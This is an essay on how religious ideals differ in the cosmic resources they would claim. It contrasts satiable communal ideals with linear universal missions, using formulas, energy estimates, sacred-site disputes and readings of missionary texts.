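# Communal Ideals and Universal Missions: What Religious and Traditional Values Would Claim of the Cosmos

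## Two kinds of religious ideal

Some religious ideals about how people should live and what should become of the world concern a single community, including its worship, discipline, children and land. Others apply to every person, and a few to every place and every being. The difference is easy to overlook while people live on one planet and lack the resources to achieve much of either kind, but it becomes large when we ask how people of different faiths might share the resources of space. Philosophers who write about the far future have discussed a more general version of this question, usually assuming that very capable artificial intelligence will make those resources available.

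An Amish church district is a congregation of a few dozen families, mostly rural, who live close enough together to worship in one another's homes. A Christian missionary society raises money and sends preachers to people who have not heard the gospel. If each group received a galaxy of some 200 billion stars, the district would need very little of it, because it already has most of what it wants. It might want more farmland for its members' grandchildren, but it would have no use for the rest of the galaxy. If the society wants the gospel preached wherever people could live, it could find work around every star, and it would then want to go on to other galaxies.

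The district has a communal ideal, about how one's own community should live and worship, that does not require anyone else to join. The society has a universal mission, which is an ideal that applies to every person, place or being. Missions use different means, ranging from persuasion to force to remaking the world itself.

### Two curves

To state the contrast exactly, let x be the share of all resources that goes to an ideal, from 0 to 1, and let v(x) be the degree to which that share realises the ideal, also from 0 to 1.

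A satiable ideal is one that a limited amount of resources realises fully or almost fully, so that more adds little or nothing. Its formula is

v(x) = min(x/s, 1)

where s is the saturation point, the share at which the ideal reaches full realisation. The curve climbs in a straight line from zero, turns a corner at s and runs flat from there on. If s is 1%, then half a percent of all resources realises half the ideal, 1% realises the whole of it, and the remaining 99% adds nothing.

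A linear ideal is one for which each added unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Its formula is

v(x) = x

and its curve is a plain diagonal from corner to corner. Ten percent of everything realises a tenth of the ideal, and only the whole of everything realises the whole. The diagonal is also what the satiable formula gives when s equals 1, so the two kinds sit at the ends of one scale. What matters about any particular ideal is where on that scale its saturation point falls.

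The formulas simplify in two ways. First, few real ideals have a sharp corner. Many probably follow a curve that keeps rising but ever more slowly, as a logarithm does, so their holders always have some use for more. Second, the formulas measure each ideal against its own full realisation, so a v of 1 for the Amish district and 0.5 for the missionary society does not mean that the Amish have gained twice as much in any sense both groups would accept.

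### How much there is to divide

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. They are finite because the universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship or signal can follow. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, a range taken from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The estimate assumes self-copying probes that travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light, and no other civilisation in the observable universe.

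*A Map of the Universe* gives a higher figure of about 2 × 10²¹ stars, roughly a thirtieth of those in the currently observable universe, but it counts every star that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. Probes are slower than radio, and passing a star is easier than settling it, so this figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a competing estimate. The difference hardly matters here, because giving a star to each of the eight billion people now alive would use less than one part in a hundred million of even the lowest figure.

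An Amish district needs much less than one star, so its ideal saturates below one part in 10¹⁸ of the reachable stars, and a galaxy would give it far more than it could use. If the missionary society's ideal is linear over all reachable stars, the same galaxy would give it only between one five-hundred-millionth and one five-millionth of what it hopes for.

This is why writers on a very abundant future ask which values are satiable. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a sufficiently rich society could use a small part of its income to nearly max out many values that have diminishing returns. For example, a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person alive would cost 5% of world output once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. They add that it might matter little whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its income in foreign aid, as long as it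 gives something.

The reasoning is sound for a satiable ideal that saturates below 0.1%, since all three gifts fully realise it. It fails for a linear ideal, because a gift of 10% is then a hundred times as good as a gift of 0.1%, and the holder has strong reason to fight over the difference.

Abundance may therefore expose disagreements that scarcity now hides. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people with very different worldviews now agree on the worth of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these goods help with almost any aim. Once everyone had as much of them as they could use, people would turn to what they value for its own sake, and there they would disagree. For example, a secular theory that values pleasure and one that values the satisfaction of preferences both favour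 good physical health today, but they would recommend very different lives for people with unlimited means. The argument is a conjecture and rests on no survey or experiment, but it also applies to religion. The Amish farmer and the missionary both want healthy children and a good harvest, and neither learns much about the other's final aims until both have these things.

### Nozick's three utopians

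The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a distinction close to this one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Its last part describes a "framework for utopia", a minimal state that protects individual rights and otherwise lets people found, join and leave whatever communities they like. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a chapter of an introduction to Nozick, uses the Amish as an example. Most outsiders think electricity improves their lives, but the Amish choose to do without it. As long as the community holds nobody captive, others have no grounds to forbid that choice.

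Nozick then asked who could accept such an arrangement, and he sorted utopians by their attitude to people who do not share their vision:

- Imperialistic utopianism "countenances the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community".
- Missionary utopianism hopes to persuade everyone to live in one kind of community, but will not force them.
- Existential utopianism hopes that a particular kind of community will exist and be viable, though not necessarily everywhere, so that those who wish to live in it can.

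An existential utopian has a communal ideal. The Amish, for example, want their districts to exist and to last, but do not need the neighbouring town to give up its cars. Missionary and imperialistic utopians both have a universal mission, but differ over how to achieve it. In *Subversive Innovation*, Borders guesses that most people interested in politics are imperialistic utopians, though his only evidence is the tone of the media.

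Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains why the existential utopian is so easy to accommodate. On Nozick's view, a utopia has to be the best world for each person in it by that person's own standards. Bader argues that such a utopia can promise to satisfy only preferences that everyone could have satisfied at once. Preferences about one's own community pass this test. External preferences, which concern what other people do with their own lives and resources, fail it because satisfying one person's often rules out satisfying another's. For example, two communities that disagree about which day is the Sabbath can each keep their own day, but they cannot both have the whole world keep it on theirs.

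Bader points out that Nozick's framework does not ban imperialistic communities, which critics have often missed. It lets their members live by their own principles as strictly as they please and stops them only from forcing those principles on outsiders. They will still resent this limit, and missionaries too will be dissatisfied as long as anyone remains unpersuaded. The framework is also not neutral in every respect, since, as Bader concedes, any set of rules between communities imposes something on those who would have preferred other rules.

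This scheme is useful, but it sorts people by what they want of others and the means they would allow themselves, not by how much they need. A community that asks nothing of its neighbours might still want to build temples without end, and its ideal would then be both existential and linear. Bader's test has the same gap. Preferences about one's own community can logically all be satisfied together, but communities also need resources. In the notation above, satiable communal ideals can all be fully satisfied only if their saturation points sum to at most 1. Whether real communities come near that limit is an empirical question about how much they consume.

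### Müller's missions and Smith's places

In his *Lecture on Missions*, given in Westminster Abbey on 3 December 1873, the Oxford philologist Max Müller classed Buddhism, Christianity and Islam as missionary religions, and Judaism, Zoroastrianism and Brahmanism (his name for the religion of the Hindus) as non-missionary. He counted a religion as missionary if its founder or first apostles recognised a duty to spread the truth and bring the whole world to acknowledge it. For Buddhism he cited the council at Pataliputra in India, which he dated to 246 BC and which sent preachers to Kashmir, Ceylon and beyond. The Brahmans, he said, wished to keep the light to themselves and punished outsiders who came close enough to hear their prayers.

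Müller's classification was also a plea for missions, and he ranked the missionary religions above the rest. Nozick separates persuasion from compulsion, but Müller put both under one heading, even though he wrote that Buddhism invites the world to come in whereas the Koran compels it. He softened that harsh reading by quoting a passage in which the believer's only task is to deliver the message.

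In the lecture, Müller repeated the complaint of political economists that each convert cost £200 and that, at the current rate of conversion, evangelising the world would take more than 200,000 years. He did not dispute the cost, and remarked that turning a European child into a Christian costs more. But he rejected the forecast because converts go on to convert others, so their numbers multiply.

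Both sides of that quarrel assumed that the work has an end. If the aim is to convert the people now alive, the mission requires the resources needed per convert times the number of people, and it is complete once they are all converted. Such an ideal is universal but satiable, and the resources needed to satisfy it would be tiny compared with those of 10¹⁸ stars. It becomes linear only if more resources mean more people to convert, or if the mission extends to the stars themselves. Müller's division doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is based on whether a religion seeks converts and not on how many there could be.

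In *Map Is Not Territory* (1978), the historian of religions Jonathan Z. Smith offered another pair of terms, "locative" and "utopian". A locative religion finds the good in every being keeping its place in a cosmic order, whose boundaries ritual maintains or restores. A utopian religion, in the literal sense of "no place", finds the good in breaking out of that order. Smith's utopian therefore differs from Nozick's, who wants a particular community to exist somewhere.

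Smith's terms "locative" and "utopian" describe attitudes to place and limits, not the size of a religion's ambitions. A locative religion may tend one shrine, or it may hold that a sacred king must keep the entire world in order. A believer who longs to escape from matter altogether is utopian in Smith's sense but has no use for a galaxy.

### One tradition can hold both

The terms satiable, linear, communal and universal describe ideals rather than whole religions. Müller's scheme classes all of Christianity as missionary, including the Amish, although an Amish district and a missionary society hold different ideals while reading the same Gospels. The Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, have a universal hope in the final victory of truth and light, but by Müller's account they do very little to win converts.

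A tradition's ideals also change over time. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it under heavy pressure from the United States government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. What a community asks for in public also depends partly on what its neighbours will tolerate. A small or vulnerable group may make no claim on outsiders because it doesn't want to, or because it sees no prospect of success.

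A single believer can also hold both kinds of ideal, and the formulas show what follows. Give the communal part of the believer's values a weight a and the universal part the remaining weight 1 − a:

v(x) = a · min(x/s, 1) + (1 − a) · x

Suppose that a is 0.99 and s is very small. A tiny share of the resources then gives the believer 99% of everything hoped for. Beyond that point, the curve keeps rising at a constant slope of 0.01 until all the resources are used. So even someone who cares 99 times as much about the home congregation as about converting the cosmos would still value every additional resource.

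## Why a community's own practice needs few resources

The communal part of such a believer's outlook needs very little, because communal duties fall on few people and ask a limited amount of each. An ideal is satiable when it meets three conditions:

- It concerns a particular people.
- Its duties have a finite content.
- Strangers who perform the same duties elsewhere do not fulfil it any further.

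Let n be the number of people the ideal concerns, c the most that any one of them needs to carry out its duties, and R the total of all resources. The saturation point is then

s = n · c / R

Naming a people limits n, and finite duties limit c. Without the condition about strangers, each new congregation anywhere would add as much value as the last, so the ideal would be linear no matter how frugally each congregation lived.

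### Duties that bind one people

In the book of Exodus, God gives Israel the Sabbath as a lasting sign between himself and that people. Rabbinic tradition counts 613 commandments for Israel and only seven for everyone else, whom the rabbis called the descendants of Noah. The seven include bans on murder, theft and idolatry, so Judaism makes some claim on outsiders, but they don't forbid gentiles to eat pork.

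The Amish Ordnung, a mostly unwritten body of rules on dress, technology and conduct, has an even narrower reach. It applies only to the members of one church district, who accept it when they choose baptism and reaffirm it twice a year before communion. A neighboring district may allow a kind of lamp or stove that this one forbids.

The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti wrote in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969) that to be human is to belong to the whole community and to take part in its beliefs, ceremonies and festivals (quoted in the Dictionary of African Christian Biography's *Mbiti, John Samuel*). In his account, anyone who left the group's religion would also lose their roots, kin and security. Traditional African religions had no founders or reformers, and each people included its own heroes in its religion. Mbiti also held that such a religion belongs to the people among whom it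 developed and cannot spread to another.

Mbiti at first wrote of African religions in the plural because about a thousand peoples each had their own religious system. Awolalu, who taught religious studies at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria, replied that the pattern is essentially the same everywhere, and Mbiti himself later came to prefer the singular. This makes little difference to the size of n, since Awolalu agreed that every locality has its own deities and festivals.

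In *Is Africa Incurably Religious?*, Platvoet and van Rinsum (2017) raise a more serious objection. They argue that Mbiti wrote as a theologian who assumed that human beings are religious by nature, which no evidence could confirm or refute. Mbiti saw African religions as a preparation for Christianity, and he counted it among their defects that they had no messianic hope and no vision of God intervening to overturn ordinary life. The objection undermines his claim that traditional societies contained no irreligious people. It weakens the narrower claim that each people's rites were its own less, though that claim also has exceptions. Platvoet and van Rinsum mention earlier work on Brazil and Cuba, where worshippers identified West African gods with Catholic saints, so these religions could take root far from home.

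A people with no final transformation of the world to wait for or work towards has one less reason to want the rest of the universe. Mbiti regretted this feature, but it is an advantage for keeping a religion's claim small.

### Duties with a limit

In the *Rule of St. Benedict*, which dates from around 530, Benedict of Nursia limits almost everything a monk consumes. Each table gets two cooked dishes, with a third if apples or fresh vegetables are available, and each monk gets a pound of bread a day. Monks should stop drinking before they have had their fill. In the Order of Saint Benedict's translation, the abbot may add something after heavy work, but never so much that a monk gets indigestion, and boys receive less than their elders. In the version that Fordham University hosts, a monk in an ordinary climate needs only a cowl, a gown, a working garment and something for the feet. The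 Rule also sets how much the monks sing in worship, which is all 150 psalms each week before they start again.

A monk who keeps this Rule needs only two gowns, so he has no personal use for the resources of a planet. But Benedictine monasteries grew rich on gifts of land, and the abbey of Cluny in Burgundy built what was for centuries the largest church in Christendom. The Rule sets precise limits on bread but doesn't limit how splendid a church can be, so a community can obey it to the letter and still spend without end.

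Classical Confucian texts set limits on mourning. The *Book of Rites* ends the "three years" of mourning for a parent in the twenty-fifth month, explaining that sorrow has not run out by then but that mourning has to stop somewhere. The texts also set the number of ancestral temples by rank: seven for the king, five for a feudal lord, three for a great officer, and one for a lower officer. Commoners make their offerings at home. Under these rules, a family that became rich would owe its ancestors no more than before, unless it also rose in rank.

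Some duties have no limit of this kind. The Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, lists several things that have no fixed measure, including acts of kindness and the study of Torah. A student can always learn more, but study takes a scholar's hours and a shelf of books, so the length of a day and of a life keeps c small even though the law sets no limit. Much longer lives would increase the resources needed only in proportion to the added years.

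### Why strangers cannot help

Confucius remarked in the *Analects* that sacrificing to spirits that are not one's own is flattery. Through the rites, descendants express what they owe to particular forebears, so even if a billion strangers on other worlds burned incense for someone's grandfather, his family would still have its own offering to make.

In Native American traditions, the place matters as well as the people. The Standing Rock Sioux writer Vine Deloria Jr. made this the theme of *God Is Red* (1973). In a passage quoted in the Fifty Books Project's *God is Red* (2020), he wrote that tribal peoples set aside the places where they had received revelations, so that they could hold ceremonies there to communicate with the spirits again. Over thousands of years on the land, they also learned which landscapes they were responsible for. According to the Blog of the APA's *Deloria's God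 Is Red and Liberationist Philosophies of Black Religion* (2023), Christianity isn't tied to a place in this way, so Christians can go anywhere and tell the people there that they lack salvation. The title of Deloria's book also refers to a place. His son explained in *Reviewer Kristen Rabe Interviews Philip Deloria* that his father thought God was red in North America, "this land".

A religion tied to its own land can still care about more than its own people. *Sacred Lands and Religious Freedom* (Deloria, 1991) describes "World Renewal" ceremonies that certain tribes hold on behalf of the earth and all forms of life. Traditional people have testified, in court and elsewhere, that they must perform some rites at set times and places so that the sun goes on shining and the stars stay in the heavens. The hoped-for benefit is vast, but the work takes only a few practitioners and a mountain,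 and a second team on another mountain would not renew the world any further. This ideal, too, is universal in its concern and still satiable.

Deloria insisted that people must stay ready for new revelations at new locations, since otherwise "all deities and spirits would be dead". The number of sacred places is therefore finite at any moment but has no fixed limit. Settlers who lived on another planet for long enough might come to hold parts of it sacred, but on his account they could not decide this for themselves, because the higher powers take the initiative.

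The condition about strangers fails most easily in traditions of worship. One Benedictine might want his own abbey to keep the Rule well, while another might want as many choirs as possible to sing the psalms, because God deserves unending praise. Both would eat the same pound of bread, but only the first monk's ideal is satiable. Benedict wrote the Rule for monks who had already chosen the life, and it sets no target for the number of abbeys, so the choice between these ideals cannot be settled from the text alone.

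### What ten billion people would use

A rough energy budget shows that the saturation points would sum to far less than 1 even if every living person belonged to such a community.

If 10 billion people, somewhat more than are alive now, each used 10 kilowatts, they would need 10¹⁴ watts in total. Ten kilowatts is about what an American uses today, including industry and transport. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so these people would use about 3 parts in 10¹³ of its output. If each person used 100 times as much, the share would be about 3 parts in 10¹¹.

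| | 10 kilowatts each | 1,000 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 10 billion people | 10¹⁴ watts | 10¹⁶ watts |
| Share of the Sun's output | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Energy for a billion years | 3 × 10³⁰ joules | 3 × 10³² joules |
| Time the Sun takes to emit that energy | 2.3 hours | 9.6 days |

The larger allowance is more reasonable than it looks, because the figure of 10 kilowatts leaves out the sunlight that falls on crops. A square metre of ground receives roughly 200 watts, averaged over day and night, so half a hectare of field receives about 1,000 kilowatts. Amish farmers would want several times that for each member of the family. The sunlight that reaches the whole Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, is a safe ceiling, because it has sustained nearly every religious practice in history. It is less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

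So far this concerns a single star, but the lowest estimate of the stars within reach was 10¹⁸. An average star shines perhaps a tenth as brightly as the Sun, so the hundredfold budget for all ten billion people is about 3 parts in 10²⁸ of the stars' combined output. An error of a factor of a thousand anywhere in the calculation would not change the conclusion.

The wish to last is harder to dismiss than the wish for luxury as a reason to need more resources. Supporting everyone for a billion years at the lower allowance would take as much energy as the Sun emits in an afternoon, but the Sabbath commandment in Exodus has no end date. A community that wants to last as long as physics permits could always use more fuel to gain more years, so strictly speaking, nothing short of everything would fully satisfy its ideal. If somebody could store all the energy the Sun gives off in a lifetime of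 ten billion years, it would support ten billion people at 10 kilowatts each for around 4 × 10²² years. Whether a believer promised that much would bargain hard for more is a question about psychology that can't be answered from scripture.

The budget also assumes that n stays at ten billion. A community that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow any fixed allowance, even if no member wants more than members of the last generation had.

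### Places that nobody can replace or divide

Some religious aims require a particular place, so resources are not always interchangeable, as this section has assumed so far. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call Haram al-Sharif, covers about 15 hectares. Neither Jews nor Muslims would accept a galaxy in exchange for it, because Jews revere it as the site of the Temple and Muslims as the place from which Muhammad ascended to heaven.

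The political scientist Ron Hassner has made the fullest study of such disputes. In *To Halve and to Hold*, an article reprinted in a SAGE collection in 2016, he traced the difficulty to three features of a sacred place. Believers regard it as a single whole that loses its value if divided, its boundaries are fixed, and it has no substitute. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, he applied the idea to the failure to settle the dispute over the Temple Mount, which led to the clashes of 2000, and to Ayodhya in India, where rival Hindu and Muslim claims ended in the destruction of a mosque in 1992.

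Breger (2021) found the same attitude on both sides in Jerusalem, where many people think that anyone who does not control a place absolutely has nothing. Some even feel that the ground loses its holiness if the other side sets foot on it. Half the site is worth nothing to people who feel this way. Their ideal has a sharp step, so the satiable formula, which rises in a straight line from zero to s, does not describe it.

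More resources elsewhere would not help here. Two communities can each have a saturation point of practically zero and still fight, because both need the same 15 hectares. Changing what the place requires of believers has sometimes helped. Hassner counts Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979 as more successful compromises. After Israel captured the Old City, it left Muslim authorities to run the Mount, which was easier to accept because leading rabbis forbade Jews to walk there on grounds of ritual purity. In Mecca, Saudi clerics ruled that soldiers could use force inside the Grand Mosque, where bloodshed is normally forbidden, to remove the militants who had seized it. Hassner therefore advises politicians to work with the religious leaders who can shape what a place means. Kono (2017), in *Sacred Space Conflicts*, thinks this approach fails and that governments should settle such cases by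 public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens of any faith could accept.

Some holy places are easier to replace than others. Deloria contrasted Gettysburg, which soldiers made sacred by dying there, with Mount Horeb, where the ground was already holy when Moses saw the burning bush. He also observed that most churches and synagogues have rituals that prepare a building for worship. A congregation that can consecrate a new building can therefore move to another star, but a people whose ceremonies belong to one mountain cannot, at least until it receives a new revelation.

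### A veto over the Moon

In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the United States Supreme Court considered a six-mile logging road the Forest Service planned to build near the ceremonial sites of three tribes in northern California. The lower courts had stopped the road because it would have made religious use of the area impossible. The Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to practise a religion did not prevent the government from using its own land as it saw fit. According to Deloria, Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, feared that a ruling for the tribes would let traditional religions decide the use of all public land. Justice Brennan, in dissent, suggested that believers should have to show why some sites are central to their practice and others are not. Deloria found this reasonable in principle but complained that courts that ask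 for such proof end up ruling on the substance of a faith.

O'Connor's worry has since extended beyond the Earth. On 21 December 2023 Buu Nygren, president of the Navajo Nation, wrote to NASA and the US Department of Transportation about a private lander due to leave for the Moon in January. The Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren asks NASA to delay January moon launch* (2023) explains that two of the companies with payloads on the lander, Celestis and Elysium Space, sell space memorial services. According to ABS-CBN News' *Navajo Nation reject sending human remains in moon mission*, the remains and DNA were to stay in the lander on the Moon for ever, and prices started at $12,995. Celestis alone had 69 "participants", including the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and a dog.

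Nygren asked for a delay and for consultation. In his letter, quoted in Native News Online's *Navajo Nation President Objects to NASA Sending Cremated Human Remains*, he called the plan "tantamount to desecration of this sacred space". Axios' *Navajo Nation fights sending human remains to the moon* (2024) noted that other Indigenous peoples also hold the Moon sacred. The Navajo Nation had also objected in 1998, when a NASA probe carried an ounce of the planetary scientist Gene Shoemaker's ashes to the Moon. According to Fronteras Desk's *NASA weighs Navajo Nation objections to taking human remains to the moon*, Nygren told reporters that NASA had promised at the time to consult Native Americans in future.

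The rocket left on 8 January 2024 with the remains on board. *Read Navajo President's Reasons for His Objection to Send Human Ashes* (Rickert, 2024) reported that the lander soon had trouble with its fuel supply, and it never reached the Moon. *Navajo President Speaker advocate for sacred celestial sites* (Navajo Nation, 2024) describes a meeting in Washington the following month, where Nygren said the Nation did not oppose exploration but did oppose federal funds for burial activities that affect Native cultures. NASA indicated it was willing to review its policies, subject to legal advice.

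The Navajo Nation's claim covers the whole Moon, but the Nation asked for no lunar land, energy or metal, so its c in the formula is zero. It has an external preference about how other people treat the Moon, and the burden falls on those people. More resources elsewhere would not help the Nation, since remains on the Moon would offend it just as much if it owned many other moons. They would help people who want a grave in space, because those people can have one elsewhere. The same rocket, for example, sent a second set of Celestis capsules into orbit around the Sun.

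How much such vetoes would take from everyone else depends on how many objects they cover. If a tradition wanted the roughly 9,000 stars visible to the naked eye left alone, everyone else would lose less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the stars within reach. They would lose nearly everything if nobody were allowed to disturb any star, though nobody in these disputes has asked for that. But people who need only a mountain for their rites, and who perform them so that the stars remain in the heavens, might well object to a civilisation that took stars apart for fuel. Their objection would then cover as much as any missionary's claim.

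### Distance from outsiders

Some communities need other people to stay away. Benedict wanted each monastery to have its water, mill and garden inside the walls, so that the monks would have no reason to wander. He also forbade monks who had been on a journey to tell the others what they had seen. The Amish keep television out of their homes. According to Platvoet and van Rinsum, Mbiti thought that the arrival of so many rival religions in colonial Africa had shaken people's sense of security and the foundations of their existence.

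More resources elsewhere can help a good deal with this need, unlike the others. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a community that settled there would wait more than eight years for the answer to any question it sent home. If it also wanted everyone else to stay at least 100 light years away, it would have to keep some 15,000 surrounding stars empty. This buffer would take vastly more resources than the community's own practice. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a buffer twice as wide would take eight times as many stars. Even so, 15,000 stars are only about one part in 10¹⁴ of the lowest estimate, so thousands of communities could each have a buffer of this size.

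Distance protects a community only partly, since radio signals cross it and a member who wants to listen can build a receiver. A community might benefit more from a rule that lets it turn missionaries away than from another thousand empty stars. Moving away would also cut many communities off from trade. Amish families sell furniture and produce to their neighbours, and a district alone around its own star would have to make everything it now buys.

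Distance doesn't help the three tribes in the *Lyng* case, whose ceremonies need privacy on one particular mountain. It would help them if nobody else had a reason to go there, for example because loggers had all the timber they could sell from somewhere else.

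## What universal missions claim

Missionaries need access to other people, which is the opposite of what communities that want distance need. How much more they need depends on their goal. One missionary may want everyone to hear the message, another may want everyone to accept it, and a third may want far more believers than there are people alive today, on as many worlds as can hold them. All three could call their aims universal, but they would want very different amounts of a shared cosmos.

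### Four formulas

Suppose people live on 100 worlds of equal population. A mission's message has reached 90 of them, and 60 have converted. The resources within reach could support 1,000 such worlds, so there is room for 900 more.

Let N be the number of inhabited worlds that exist whatever the mission does, H the number of those that have heard the message, and C the number that have converted. Let B be the number of worlds of believers, including any that the mission founds itself, and K the largest number of worlds that the resources could support. Universal missions then take at least four forms:

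- Offering: everyone must hear the message, so v = H/N.
- Conversion: value rises with each existing being who joins, so v = C/N.
- Increase: value rises with each new worshipper, whether a convert or a newly created being, so v = B/K.
- Completeness: nothing counts until everyone has joined, so v = 1 if C = N, and v = 0 otherwise.

| | Offering | Conversion | Increase | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
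| 90 worlds have heard, 60 have converted | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| All 100 have heard, 60 have converted | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| All 100 have heard, 99 have converted | 1 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0 |
| All 100 have converted | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| As in the first row, but believers found 100 new worlds | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but other people found 100 new worlds, which have not heard | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 |

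Only the ideal of increase is linear in resources. If each world uses a thousandth of all resources, B/K is the share of resources that believers use, which gives the diagonal v(x) = x. When all 100 worlds have converted, this ideal is only a tenth fulfilled. Offering and conversion can both reach 1 without anyone settling another planet, though other people can lower them by having children or founding colonies.

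A missionary might prefer to count converts rather than measure their share of the population. The score in the last row would then stay at 60, and the new worlds would be an opportunity instead of a loss. By either measure, the mission would have more people to reach.

If only complete conversion counts, converting 99 of 100 worlds has no value until the last one converts too. Few people may hold such a strict ideal, but a softer version behaves in much the same way. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* discusses views that put a ceiling on the value of good things and count bad things separately. Suppose that the good of k believing worlds is k/(k + 1), and that the harm of k unbelieving worlds is given by the same formula. The total, good minus harm, is then about 0.01 when 60 worlds have converted, 0.49 when 99 have, and 0.99 when all have, so the last conversion still adds about half of the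 achievable value. Forethought finds the same pattern on a larger scale, where one star system's worth of bad things among 10²² stars is enough to lose half of the achievable value.

### Making disciples of all nations

At the end of Matthew's Gospel, the risen Jesus tells his followers to "make disciples of all nations", baptising them and teaching them to keep his commands (28:19–20). Many of the Protestant reformers thought this command was only for the apostles. William Carey, an English Baptist who later became a missionary in India, replied in 1792 that baptism would then have lapsed too, since Jesus commands it in the same sentence.

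Mott (1900), in *The Evangelization of the World in This Generation*, read the verse as a call to offer the gospel to everyone. John R. Mott, an American Methodist, worked for the Student Volunteer Movement, which recruited college students as missionaries. The book's title was the movement's watchword, and it meant giving everyone alive "an adequate opportunity to know Jesus Christ as their Saviour". Mott denied that it meant converting the world, because the results lay with the hearers and the Spirit of God. He also denied that it meant making the world's institutions Christian, which he thought would take centuries.

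An adequate opportunity takes more than one sermon. Mott agreed with the German mission scholar Gustav Warneck that people can reject the gospel only if they have understood it, and he expected that this might require long and patient instruction. Christianity Today's *The Supreme and Determining Aim of Missions* (1974) warns Christians not to suppose they have done their duty once they have spoken Christ's name to the world, but it does not make them responsible for converting it. Robert Wilder, another leader of the student volunteers, stated most clearly where the duty ends. Christianity Today quotes him as saying that the church should present the gospel to every soul in such a way that responsibility for what happens next rests "on each man's head for himself".

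The main difficulty for the offering reading is the verb "make disciples", since a teacher whose pupils all hear the lesson and then walk out has not made any. Mott partly conceded this. He called preaching to everyone the first and most important part of the duty, but added that baptism, new churches and training had to follow. Elsewhere in the book he described evangelisation as a means to "enthroning Christ" in every human relationship, from family life to international affairs. Someone who accepts Mott's whole programme therefore holds a satiable ideal of offering within a larger ideal of conversion.

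Readers also disagree about what to count. The Greek word for "nations", *ethne*, can mean peoples, and the missionary strategist Ralph Winter argued in 1974 that missions should aim at every people with a distinct language and culture rather than every country. If a people counts as reached once it has its own church that can spread the message further, a mission could finish with 100 congregations, one on each world, even if most of the inhabitants never joined.

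Matthew 24:14 fits a mission to offer the gospel better than a mission to convert everyone, because it foretells that the gospel will be preached in the whole world as a testimony to all nations, "and then the end will come", and testimony requires hearers but not converts. Some interpreters think this preaching was completed long ago, since the letter to the Colossians says the gospel had already been proclaimed to every creature under heaven (1:23). Others think it is unfinished. There is a separate dispute over whether believers can bring the end nearer by finishing it, which Mott avoided by insisting that his watchword required no particular eschatology.

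### Reconciling all things

The same letter to the Colossians makes the much wider claim that God chose through Christ "to reconcile to himself all things, whether on earth or in heaven" (1:20). Rutledge (2019) quotes this verse in *Tempering the Cosmic Scope Problem in Christian Soteriology* and takes it to mean that redemption extends beyond humanity.

On its face, Colossians 1:20 describes God reconciling all things, without exception. The third-century theologian Origen hoped that every rational creature would finally return to God, and Christian universalists still cite the verse. Others reply that the letter later describes Christ disarming hostile powers and leading them in a triumphal procession (2:15), so some things may be pacified without being saved. On that reading, the reconciliation can be complete even if some opponents are defeated rather than won over. On either reading,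 God does the reconciling, so the verse does not directly instruct believers to do it.

Jesus' parable of the lost sheep happens to use the same numbers as the worked example. A shepherd with 100 sheep leaves 99 to search for the one that has strayed, and heaven rejoices more over one sinner who repents than over 99 people who have no need to. The parable fits conversion at least as well as completeness. A believer in completeness could cite it as proof that 99 are not enough, but a shepherd who cared equally about every sheep would also go after the missing one, because the others are already safe.

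### Filling the world with worshippers

Increase has less direct support in the texts missionaries usually quote. In Psalm 150, the psalmist calls on everything that breathes to praise God, but does not ask anyone to create more living things. In Genesis, God tells the first humans to be fruitful and multiply, but the command is to fill the earth, which is finite.

Rabbinic law set a minimum for the duty to have children. According to the Mishnah, a man may stop once he has two sons, in the view of the school of Shammai, or a son and a daughter, in the view of the school of Hillel. The Talmud also records advice to keep having children in old age, so the minimum isn't the whole ideal. But the minimum of two children per couple would only keep a population at about its present size.

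In the Qur'an, God says he created jinn and humankind only so that they would worship him (51:56). The verse gives the purpose of the creatures that exist, and God then says he wants no provision from them. This makes the passage an awkward basis for arguing that more creatures would serve the purpose better, or that God needs more worshippers.

The case for ever more worship therefore usually depends on a further premise, that each additional act of worship is good in itself and that such goods add up. The Benedictine who wants as many choirs as possible accepts this premise, so he would see a galaxy full of monasteries as only a small start, just as the missionary society saw a galaxy.

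### Conveying and compelling

Several passages in the Qur'an describe a mission of offering, in which the Prophet's task is limited to delivering the message. The plainest is "The Messenger's only duty is to convey" (5:99). In another, the Prophet is asked whether he would compel people to believe when God could have made everyone on earth a believer but did not (10:99). The eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali asked, much as Warneck would, what counts as having heard. He excused people who had never heard of Muhammad and those who had heard only slanders about him. If ten of the 100 worlds had received only hostile rumours, al-Ghazali would not have counted them in H.

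The best-known verse on the subject is 2:256, "There is no compulsion in religion". Muslim scholars have read it in at least three ways:

- Some early commentators held that later verses commanding war had abrogated it.
- Others limited it to Jews, Christians and similar communities. They cited a report about families in Medina whose sons had grown up as Jews, and who wanted to force them into Islam.
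- Many modern scholars treat it as a general principle, because faith without consent would be worthless.

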